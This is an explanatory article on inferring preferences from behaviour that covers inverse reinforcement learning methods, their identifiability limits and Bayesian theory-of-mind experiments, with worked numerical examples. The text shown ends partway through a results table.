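# Inferring Preferences from Behaviour, Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Value Learning

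## The question and the concepts it needs

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Suppose an observer sees a woman walk past an apple on the nearest table, cross the room and pick up a pear. The observer concludes that she prefers the pear. Her walk supports this conclusion because taking the apple would have required less time and effort. If she had taken the apple, the observer would have learned less, because she might prefer apples or might just not have felt like crossing the room.

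Infants seem to draw the same kind of conclusion. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants an animated character that would clear a medium-sized obstacle to reach one target, but only a small obstacle to reach another. The obstacles were barriers, ramps or gaps, depending on the experiment. The character then chose between the two targets when both were equally easy to reach. Infants looked longer when it chose the target it had worked less hard to reach, about 27 seconds against 22. Researchers interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the character to prefer the target it had worked harder to reach.

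Five-year-olds can also take convenience into account when they infer what someone prefers. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) describe a puppet that took crackers over cookies when both were the same distance away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Counting choices would give a tie, yet the children judged that the puppet preferred crackers.

Computer systems can also make inferences of this sort. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the behaviour of simulated agents moving about a grid. After one agent took a long path to a distant object, the network predicted that the agent would go for the same object again, wherever it started. The researchers wrote that their network was "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning", meaning that it inferred goals from a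 handful of examples. They added that such models "will be important for value alignment", the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values.

Together, the two remarks suggest that watching people could help us build machines that serve them. If a system can work out what people want by watching them, how much of the work of aligning it with human values remains? Rabinowitz and colleagues pointed out one gap, which is that their method, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, did not require the network to infer anyone's reward function explicitly.

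Three areas of research bear on the question. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a numerical score that represents what the agent wants. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for it, teaching machines a skill by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising. In *value learning*, an AI system learns what humans value so that it can act on those values. The areas overlap. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger) treats human theory of mind as a form of IRL, in which people use a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions to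 infer the beliefs and desires behind the actions they see.

### Five tasks for an observer

The *observer* is whatever system watches and models what it sees. The *observed agent* is the person, animal or program it watches. An observer of the woman with the pear might try to do five different things.

Predicting her behaviour is the least demanding task. A tally of her past trips may be enough to predict that she will cross the room again tomorrow, even though it contains nothing about what she wants.

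An observer that attributes a goal goes further and treats the pear as the thing she is after. If a sofa blocks her usual path, this observer has reason to expect her to go around it, which it would not have from the tally alone.

An observer who knows her goal on one occasion still doesn't know how much she wants the pear or what she would give up for it. To learn that, the observer has to recover a reward function that also holds in new situations, such as when the pear is upstairs or when there is also a plum. Jara-Ettinger points out that commonly used reward functions help predict an agent's immediate actions, but do not show where the rewards come from or what they would be somewhere new. Someone who goes out for coffee may want the coffee, the company of friends or both, and may pass over the better café only because a meeting starts soon. Several reward functions usually fit the same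 behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard assumptions, this ambiguity does no harm while a system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but safe transfer to a new environment is not guaranteed.

Representing human values is an even larger task. A score for fruit covers very little of what the woman cares about. It may also include things she would not endorse, such as a craving she is trying to overcome, and it leaves out other people's values, which may conflict with hers.

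Lastly, a system might act on those values, but it can know them without doing so. A con artist can understand a victim's wishes without trying to fulfil them. Jara-Ettinger lists, among the uses of IRL, robots that infer where pedestrians are heading to avoid hitting them, and systems that infer a person's reward function and then adopt it. Both make the same kind of inference, but only the systems that adopt the reward function pursue what the person wants. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a way to reconstruct an agent's policy by observing its surroundings, describes that task as "purely epistemic", a matter of knowing rather than doing. It also holds that IRL cannot be a complete alignment strategy in itself, for the practical reason that IRL needs prepared recordings that pair what the agent observed with what it did, and in many settings nobody has them.

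Success at one of these tasks does not establish success at the next. The following sections cover them in order. For some purposes the early tasks are enough. As Skalse and Abate note, an engineer who uses IRL to make a machine imitate a skill need not care whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the imitation. The match does matter if the aim is to learn what the demonstrator actually wants.

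### A corridor with two pieces of fruit

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *gridworld*, a toy environment made of squares, is enough to define the terms. The one used here is a corridor of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The woman starts on square 1. The apple is on square 2 and the pear is on square 5, and the episode ends when she takes either.

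A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it is the square she stands on. An *action* is something she can do in a state. Here she can step left, step right, or take the fruit if there is any. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next through an action. In this corridor the outcomes are certain, so a step right from square 2 always leads to square 3. If the floor were icy, she might slip and stay where she was, and a full description of the environment would give the probability of each outcome.

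A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Keep stepping right, and take the pear on square 5" and "toss a coin on every square" are both policies.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each transition to represent what the agent wants. In this example, taking the apple scores 4, taking the pear scores 10, and every step scores −1 for the effort. These numbers represent the fact that the woman likes both fruits, likes the pear more, and would rather not walk. She need not have the numbers in her head.

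An observer might look for the reward function instead of copying the policy because, in Ng and Russell's words, the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's introduction to IRL, *Learning from humans*). If the two fruits in the corridor are swapped, a policy copied from the woman still leads to square 5, where the apple now lies. The reward function still scores the pear at 10, so a machine that plans with it goes to the pear's new place. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when the machine has to outperform the person it learned from, or when people need to be able to interpret what it learned.

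*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every time step before it arrives. The total that an agent collects over time is then

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a pear that is three steps away counts for 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

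The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted total an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible next states $s'$. If the woman is on square 2, with the apple at her feet, taking the apple is worth 4. Walking on to the pear takes three steps, which contribute −1, −0.9 and −0.81, and then brings 7.29, for a total of 4.58. Stepping left only delays her, and comes to 1.81. If she acts optimally, she therefore leaves the apple and walks on to the pear.

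The margin is small, and it depends on her patience. If γ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the walk to the pear is worth only 2.68, so she takes the apple, even though she likes each fruit as much as before.

The *regret* of a policy is the expected total under the best possible policy minus the expected total under that policy, with both totals scored by the agent's true reward function. If a machine fetching fruit for the patient woman starts from square 2 and always takes the apple, its regret is 4.58 minus 4, or 0.58. Regret matters for safety because a machine can act optimally according to the reward function it inferred and still have a large regret according to the woman's true one.

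### Planners and behavioural models

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for whatever turns the woman's likes and dislikes into steps along the corridor. Formally, the planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so $\pi = p(R)$. It contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The patient and the impatient woman in the corridor have the same reward function but different planners.

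The observer sees what the agent does, but not her reward function or her planner. To infer what she wants from what she does, the observer needs an assumption about how her planner works. This assumption is called the *behavioural model*, and it may not match her actual planner.

What the observer infers depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose it already knows that the apple is worth 4 to her and each step is worth −1, and it sees her pass the apple on her way to the pear. If it assumes that she plans perfectly with γ = 0.9, the pear must be worth at least 9.2 to her, since otherwise she would have done better to stop at the apple. If it assumes γ = 0.8, the pear must be worth at least 12.6.

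Perfect planning is a harsh assumption to make about people. They get distracted and misjudge things, and under a model of perfect planning a single slip is impossible, so the observer has to explain it as something the person wanted. Many researchers therefore use a softer model, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but none is ruled out:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big).$$

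To find the probability of an action in a given state, the observer multiplies its Q-value by a parameter β (beta), takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular model of its kind in reward inference, and call β the "rationality constant". Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, which can mislead readers because a higher temperature in physics means more randomness, while a higher β means less.

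For the patient woman on square 2, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Action | Q-value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right, towards the pear | 4.58 | 33.3% | 61.6% | 99.7% |
| Take the apple | 4.00 | 33.3% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Step left | 1.81 | 33.3% | 3.9% | almost 0% |

At β = 0, she picks at random, so an observer can't learn which fruit she likes by watching her. As β grows, her behaviour approaches perfect planning. In between, she makes a mistake less often the worse it is for her. At β = 1, she settles for the apple about a third of the time because it is nearly as good as the pear, but she rarely turns back because that is much worse.

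Boltzmann rationality therefore treats mistakes as noise. It fits a person who makes occasional mistakes, and fewer when more is at stake. It fits less well when people err consistently in the same direction, for example through impatience or loss aversion, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human departures from rationality are often systematic in this way.

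## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the costs it minimises. In the 1970s, economists worked on inferring people's utility functions from their choices. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) then posed the problem for machine learning. In Russell's version, the observer has to determine which reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances. The observer may also have a record of what the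 agent could sense and a model of the environment.

### Why a reward of zero fits everything

Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the problem a precise mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows the environment, meaning its states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state. A policy π is then optimal for a reward function $R$ exactly when

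$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

holds for every action $a$. Here $R$ is a column of numbers, one for each state. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, $P_a$ contains the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy. So the inequality requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as the states that $a$ leads to.

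The bound on the pear in the corridor is an inequality of this sort. The pear had to be worth at least 9.2 to the patient woman, which rules out a value of 9 but not 10, 50 or 1,000.

If every reward is zero, all the inequalities hold for any policy. The woman gets nothing whether she takes the apple or walks past it, so neither choice can be a mistake. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of further observation rules out this solution, because an agent that cares about nothing could happen to behave just like one that cares about something. Cao and colleagues give another solution, in which the agent gets a positive reward for whatever it did and zero for everything else, so an observer learns only that the woman likes doing what she does.

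Fitting the behaviour is therefore not enough, and the observer needs some further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

### Maximum margin and feature matching

Ng and Russell's own rule was to prefer the reward function that makes the observed behaviour look best compared with the alternatives. In each state, the observer takes the gap in value between the action it saw and the next-best action, and it looks for the reward function that makes the sum of these gaps as large as possible:

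$$\max_R \; \sum_s \left( \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda\,|R(s)| \right).$$

$P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows of the two matrices for state $s$. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises large rewards, so the solution tends to give most states a reward of zero. A cap on the size of each reward stops the gaps from growing without limit. Everything here is linear in $R$, so standard linear programming can solve it quickly.

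The rule excludes the zero reward whenever some other reward gives a positive score, but it can exaggerate preferences. Suppose the observer uses it on the patient woman and holds the cost of a step at 1. Because she walked past the apple, lowering the apple's score widens the gap between passing it and taking it. The penalty also lowers the apple's score, so it ends up at 0. But she likes apples, and would have taken this one if there had been no pear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects IRL with a related field of economics, reports a broader objection to margin methods. They assume the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

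Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed instead to make a machine perform a task as well as an expert, in cases such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade speed against safety and comfort. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(s)$ with unknown weights $w$, so $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane or too close to the car ahead.

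The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The expected total reward of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the machine's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, and the weights have length at most 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most ε. This holds for any such weights, so the machine can match the expert's total to within ε without knowing them.

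The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It then looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats this until no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. Some mixture of the policies found then performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge, however, that "we may never recover the expert's reward function".

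### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

The methods so far look for a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) instead gives every candidate reward function a probability and updates it as the observer sees more behaviour. If $D$ is a set of observed state-action pairs, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

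$P(R)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the reward function before any observations. The fraction is the Boltzmann model, where $Q_R$ denotes the Q-values that follow from $R$.

Suppose a boy can fetch a red sweet 2 steps away or a blue one 4 steps away. Each step reduces his reward by 1, with no discounting. The observer considers two hypotheses. Under A, both sweets are worth 6 to the boy. Under B, red is worth 6 and blue is worth 10. If the observer sets β to 0.5 and treats the trip as a single choice, the chances of the boy choosing each sweet are as follows.

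| Hypothesis | Red, after the walk | Blue, after the walk | Chance that he chooses blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red 6, blue 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.269 |
| B: red 6, blue 10 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.731 |

If the observer starts from even odds and the boy chooses blue, the probability of B rises to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269), which is 0.731. Each blue choice multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 2.72, so a second one raises the probability to 0.881. A red choice divides the odds by the same amount, so one blue choice and one red choice leave them even.

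The observer learns more from one choice when it assumes the boy is more reliable. A single blue choice raises B to only 0.550 when β is 0.1, but to above 0.999 when β is 5.

The zero reward is no longer a problem. Under the Boltzmann model, a boy who cared about nothing, not even the walking, would choose blue half the time. Ten blue choices in a row are therefore about 45 times more likely under B than under the zero reward.

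Listing every hypothesis about the reward function is practical only when there are a handful. For larger sets, Ramachandran and Amir used random sampling, in which the computer repeatedly makes a small change to the reward function, works out how an agent with the new reward would plan, and keeps or rejects the change according to how well it fits the observed behaviour. Planning again after each change makes the method slow, and researchers are still looking for faster approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example.

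Ziebart and colleagues (2008) took up a problem with feature matching, which is that many different mixtures of policies can match an expert's features equally well. They chose the distribution over trajectories that matches the features and is otherwise as random as possible. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. Entropy measures randomness, so the method has the name *maximum-entropy IRL*. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ comes out as

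$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\tau)}{Z(w)},$$

where $f_\tau$ adds up the features along the trajectory and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The observer picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The slope of the average log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the features that the model expects under the current weights. If the expert spends more time in the right-hand lane than the model expects, the algorithm raises the weight on that lane, and it continues until the two agree. For the boy's two possible trips, the formula gives the same 0.269 and 0.731 once β has gone into the weights.

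The method is less convincing when chance plays a part. Cao and colleagues argue that the usual form of the trajectory formula then amounts to treating the agent as myopic, as if it chose by immediate reward alone. In 2010 Ziebart published a version that avoids this, *maximum causal entropy*, in which the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H\big(\pi(s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

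$H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and α sets how much weight that entropy gets. Skalse and Abate give a reason why people might behave a little as the formula describes. The formula favours plans that leave room for error, and people may do the same. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes badly wrong if she misses a connection.

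### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart even with unlimited data and an exactly correct behavioural model.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour, so the observer can't tell what units the rewards are in. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. Larger rewards do make a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices more consistent, but a higher β has the same effect, so the observer can work out the scale only if it already knows β. If every reward and cost in the boy's example doubles and β falls to 0.25, he chooses blue as often as before.

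*Potential shaping* moves reward from one time to another. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the episode has ended, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later. The loss is discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, the only term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The values of all plans from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

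*Redistribution over next states* applies when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose the floor is icy, so a step succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the woman where she was. A reward function that gives her −1 for every attempt is indistinguishable from one that gives her −11 when she moves and +9 when she slips, because both average −1 per attempt. Outcomes that never happen in the environment can have any reward.

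Skalse and colleagues proved that potential shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities left when the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β or maximises causal entropy with a known α. Optimal behaviour reveals less about the rewards, because it can stay the same when the rewards change, as long as the same actions remain best. A boy who never errs would choose blue over red every time, whether he liked it slightly more or vastly more. If he sometimes chooses red by mistake, the observer can use how often he does so to estimate how much more he likes blue.

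Scaling, shaping and redistribution all leave the ranking of policies unchanged in the environment where the observer learned the reward, so a machine that plans there with any of the candidate rewards will choose a policy that is also best under the true reward. An observer that learned from a perfectly optimal agent can identify the best policies but can't rank the others, so a machine that fails to find the best policy may choose a bad one.

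The candidate reward functions can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose a woman on her way to work can go straight there, which is worth 5 to her, or go through a park, which is worth 2 on the way in and 2 on the way out. With γ at 0.9, the park route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so she goes straight. Potential shaping with Φ equal to 20 in the park and 0 elsewhere makes entering the park worth 20 and leaving it −18, but the total is still 3.8. If a machine then plans for her with γ at 0.8, the park route is worth 3.6 under her real reward but 5.6 under the shaped one, so a machine using the shaped reward takes her through the park.

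The icy floor gives a similar result. If someone clears the ice, every step succeeds. A machine with the second reward function now loses 11 for each step, so it won't cross even one square to fetch a pear worth 10.

Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly but is as far from the true one as their measure allows. For the discount factor, this holds in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next.

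This is a worst case, and an algorithm that favours simple rewards may well avoid such odd candidates. Researchers can also rule out redistribution by allowing only rewards that ignore the next state. That helps only if the agent's real reward has this form, which researchers can't confirm from behaviour in one environment.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Russell's statement of the problem included behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", but according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most later work used data from a single fixed environment.

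A second environment can distinguish hypotheses that the first cannot, as the example of the boy and the sweets shows. Under hypothesis B, he chooses blue with probability 0.731. Under a hypothesis C, red is worth 6, blue is worth 8 and walking doesn't reduce a sweet's value to him. Blue is again ahead by 2, so the probability is also 0.731, and repeating the same trip cannot separate B from C. If the blue sweet is instead 8 steps away, the walk leaves blue worth only 2 against 4 for red under B, and the probability of choosing blue falls to 0.269, while under C it stays at 0.731.

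Amin and Singh turned this idea into a procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent at even odds, the state's reward is halfway between theirs. One environment can test many states at once, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, fewer than 30 are enough. The recovered rewards are exact up to scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what the agent would do in any environment.

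Amin and Singh acknowledge that few experimenters have this much power, so they also considered one who can only put up walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to square X, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent also values square Y, which lies on the way. The experimenter can rearrange the walls so that the agent has to choose between a long walk to X and a short walk to Y.

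They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the maximum-margin rule's largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best penalty setting. When the experimenter can use several mazes, they proved that always choosing the next maze guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards requires only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

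Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for maximum-causal-entropy agents without designing the environments. They showed that the reward functions that fit a given policy are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. The observer is therefore missing one number per state, namely how good the agent considers its future from there. Behaviour mixes immediate reward with expectations about the future, and a single environment doesn't separate them. If the observer sees the same reward at work under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, it gets a second set of equations, which usually determines the reward up to a constant.

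In practice, the two environments must not be too similar, or small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the recovered reward. The agent must also have the same reward function in both, which is easier to arrange for a simulated agent than for a person.

But a machine may not need the complete reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied transition probabilities can guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly ambiguous. Work on choosing observations for this purpose continues, for example in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

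### Imitating a skill and finding out what someone wants

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what IRL is used for. For *imitation learning*, where a machine only has to copy a skill, any reward that produces good enough behaviour will do. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only this use, because it concerns how well the machine performs, not whether its weights match the expert's. A machine that fetches sweets for the boy in the original room can use B or C, because it brings him blue either way.

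*Preference elicitation* aims to find out what the person wants, so the difference between B and C matters. Suppose the machine could carry the blue sweet to him and save him the walk. This is worth 4 to him under B and nothing under C. He has never had this option, so the machine has no behaviour to copy and must work from the reasons for his earlier choices.

Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to a new policy. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policy changes, so a model that only describes their old behaviour can predict their new behaviour badly. Similarly, a machine that has to imitate an expert in an unfamiliar environment needs a reward that stays reliable there, even though learning what the expert wants is still not a goal in itself.

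Helping someone usually means giving them options they didn't have before, so a machine that helps people relies on preference elicitation much more than on imitation. Most of IRL's successes have been in imitation and prediction, and they are weaker evidence that it can find out what people want.

### Where researchers use it now

Driving is still one of the main applications. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites successful efforts to infer reward functions from expert drivers, use them to predict trajectories and then guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar places. Recent work also cites applications to robots that move politely among pedestrians and to the study of how people walk with robotic assistance.

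IRL now appears in robotics textbooks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as a branch of imitation learning, in which a robot recovers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Much current research is aimed at making IRL practical outside simulations. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) deals with learning rewards for real robots from only a few demonstrations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) deals with learning from observation, where the robot sees what happens but has no record of the demonstrator's actions.

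Robots can now also learn rewards from human preferences, video and touch. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites these methods alongside the classic IRL papers.

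## How Bayesian theory of mind infers goals and beliefs

Cognitive scientists studying how people understand one another reached nearly the same mathematics as IRL, which began as a way for machines to learn from observed behaviour. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people have a mental model of how a sensible agent pursues a goal, and that they use it in reverse to infer someone's goal from their actions.

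Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared understanding actions to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns goals and beliefs into actions, and an observer has to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions. They called this inference *inverse planning*, and gave "inverse reinforcement learning" as another name.

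### Inferring a goal from a path

Baker and colleagues showed participants animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Their model of the alien is a simple planner. Every step costs it 1, or about 1.4 if the step is diagonal, until it reaches its goal. It chooses its steps by the Boltzmann rule, so it usually takes a short route but sometimes strays. This gives a probability for any path under each goal, and Bayes' rule turns these into a probability for each goal:

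$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{maze}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{maze})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{maze}).$$

The formula includes the maze because the same path can suggest different goals in different surroundings. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the alien walked around this wall, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal than when the wall was solid, even though the path was the same. The model gives the same result because an alien heading for B is less likely to take a long route when a shorter one exists.

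The last term, the prior, also determines which explanations the observer can consider. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back. An observer that assumes she has one fixed goal has to treat the turn as noise. One that allows goals to change can consider that she changed her mind, and one that allows errands along the way can consider that she just posted a letter and is now heading somewhere else. Baker and colleagues built a version of the model for each of these three assumptions and compared them with a rule of thumb based only on the latest move.

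When 16 people judged the alien's goal during its walk, the version with changing goals correlated best with their ratings, at 0.97, against 0.82 for the fixed goal. The rule of thumb reached 0.96, because all the models made much the same predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differed when the latest moves were ambiguous. If the alien had gone around the wall despite the gap and was now moving in a direction that suited A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb gave them about equal probability, because it did not use the earlier part of the path.

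In another experiment, 23 people watched up to four trips by one alien and then predicted its route from a new starting point. This time the version with errands correlated best with people's predictions, at 0.96. The version with changing goals reached 0.54, because it accounted for every detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more such changes. The fixed-goal version always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was about zero.

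A plan with an extra stop has a lower prior probability, so a Bayesian observer is less likely to infer a stop from every small deviation in a path. The evidence for a stop becomes strong when the alien passes through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points. Similarly, watching an agent in several environments helps to narrow down its reward function.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the alien had no real goal for participants to get right or wrong. The results are good evidence about how people attribute goals, but they don't show how often people are right.

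### The food-truck experiment

The maze model also assumes that the agent knows the maze. People often act on mistaken beliefs, and an observer who overlooks this can misjudge what they want. Jara-Ettinger gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. You might think she forgot, until you remember that the café has another branch next to her office, where she is probably waiting.

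Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended inverse planning to such cases. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

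Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck appears nowhere in the scene.

The model treats the student as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planner that is unsure what state the world is in and acts on probabilities. For a single action, it applies Bayes' rule in this form:

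$$P(B_0, B_1, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S).$$

$S$ is the situation, including where the trucks are. $P(P \mid S)$ is the chance that the student has the percept $P$ in that situation, which depends on his line of sight. $P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)$ describes how a percept changes his belief from $B_0$ to $B_1$. $P(A \mid B_1, D)$ is the Boltzmann rule, which gives the chance that he takes action $A$ if he has belief $B_1$ and desires $D$. The last factor is the prior. The full model repeats the calculation along the whole path.

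A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how beliefs and desires combine. Suppose the student values his favourite food at 10, his second choice at 5 and his last at 0, and each step he walks subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 1 step from his office, the corner of the building is 3 steps away and the far spot is 5. At the office, he chooses between the Korean truck and whatever he expects in the far spot. At the corner, he sees the Lebanese truck and chooses between it and the Korean one, each 2 steps away. With β at 0.5 and equal prior odds, three of the possible hypotheses compare as follows.

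| Hypothesis | Chance of passing the Korean truck | Chance of turning back at the corner | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican best and Korean second, expects Mexican | 0.622 | 0.924 | 91% |
| Likes Lebanese best and Korean second, expects Lebanese | 0.622 | 0.076 | 7% |
| Likes Korean best and Mexican second, expects Mexican | 0.011 | 0.993 | 2% |

Now suppose the observer wrongly assumes that the student knew from the start that the Lebanese truck was there. With the same three sets of tastes, the probability that he likes Lebanese food best rises to 81%, although he has just refused it. This observer finds it more likely that he made a mistake at the corner than that he walked a long way towards food he didn't want. So a wrong assumption about someone's beliefs can lead to a wrong inference about their preferences.

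In the first of two experiments, Baker and colleagues recruited 17 people from a pool at MIT and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. The participants watched variations on the student's walk. They rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck, and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers compared their ratings with the full model and three simpler ones over 73 scenarios:

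| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
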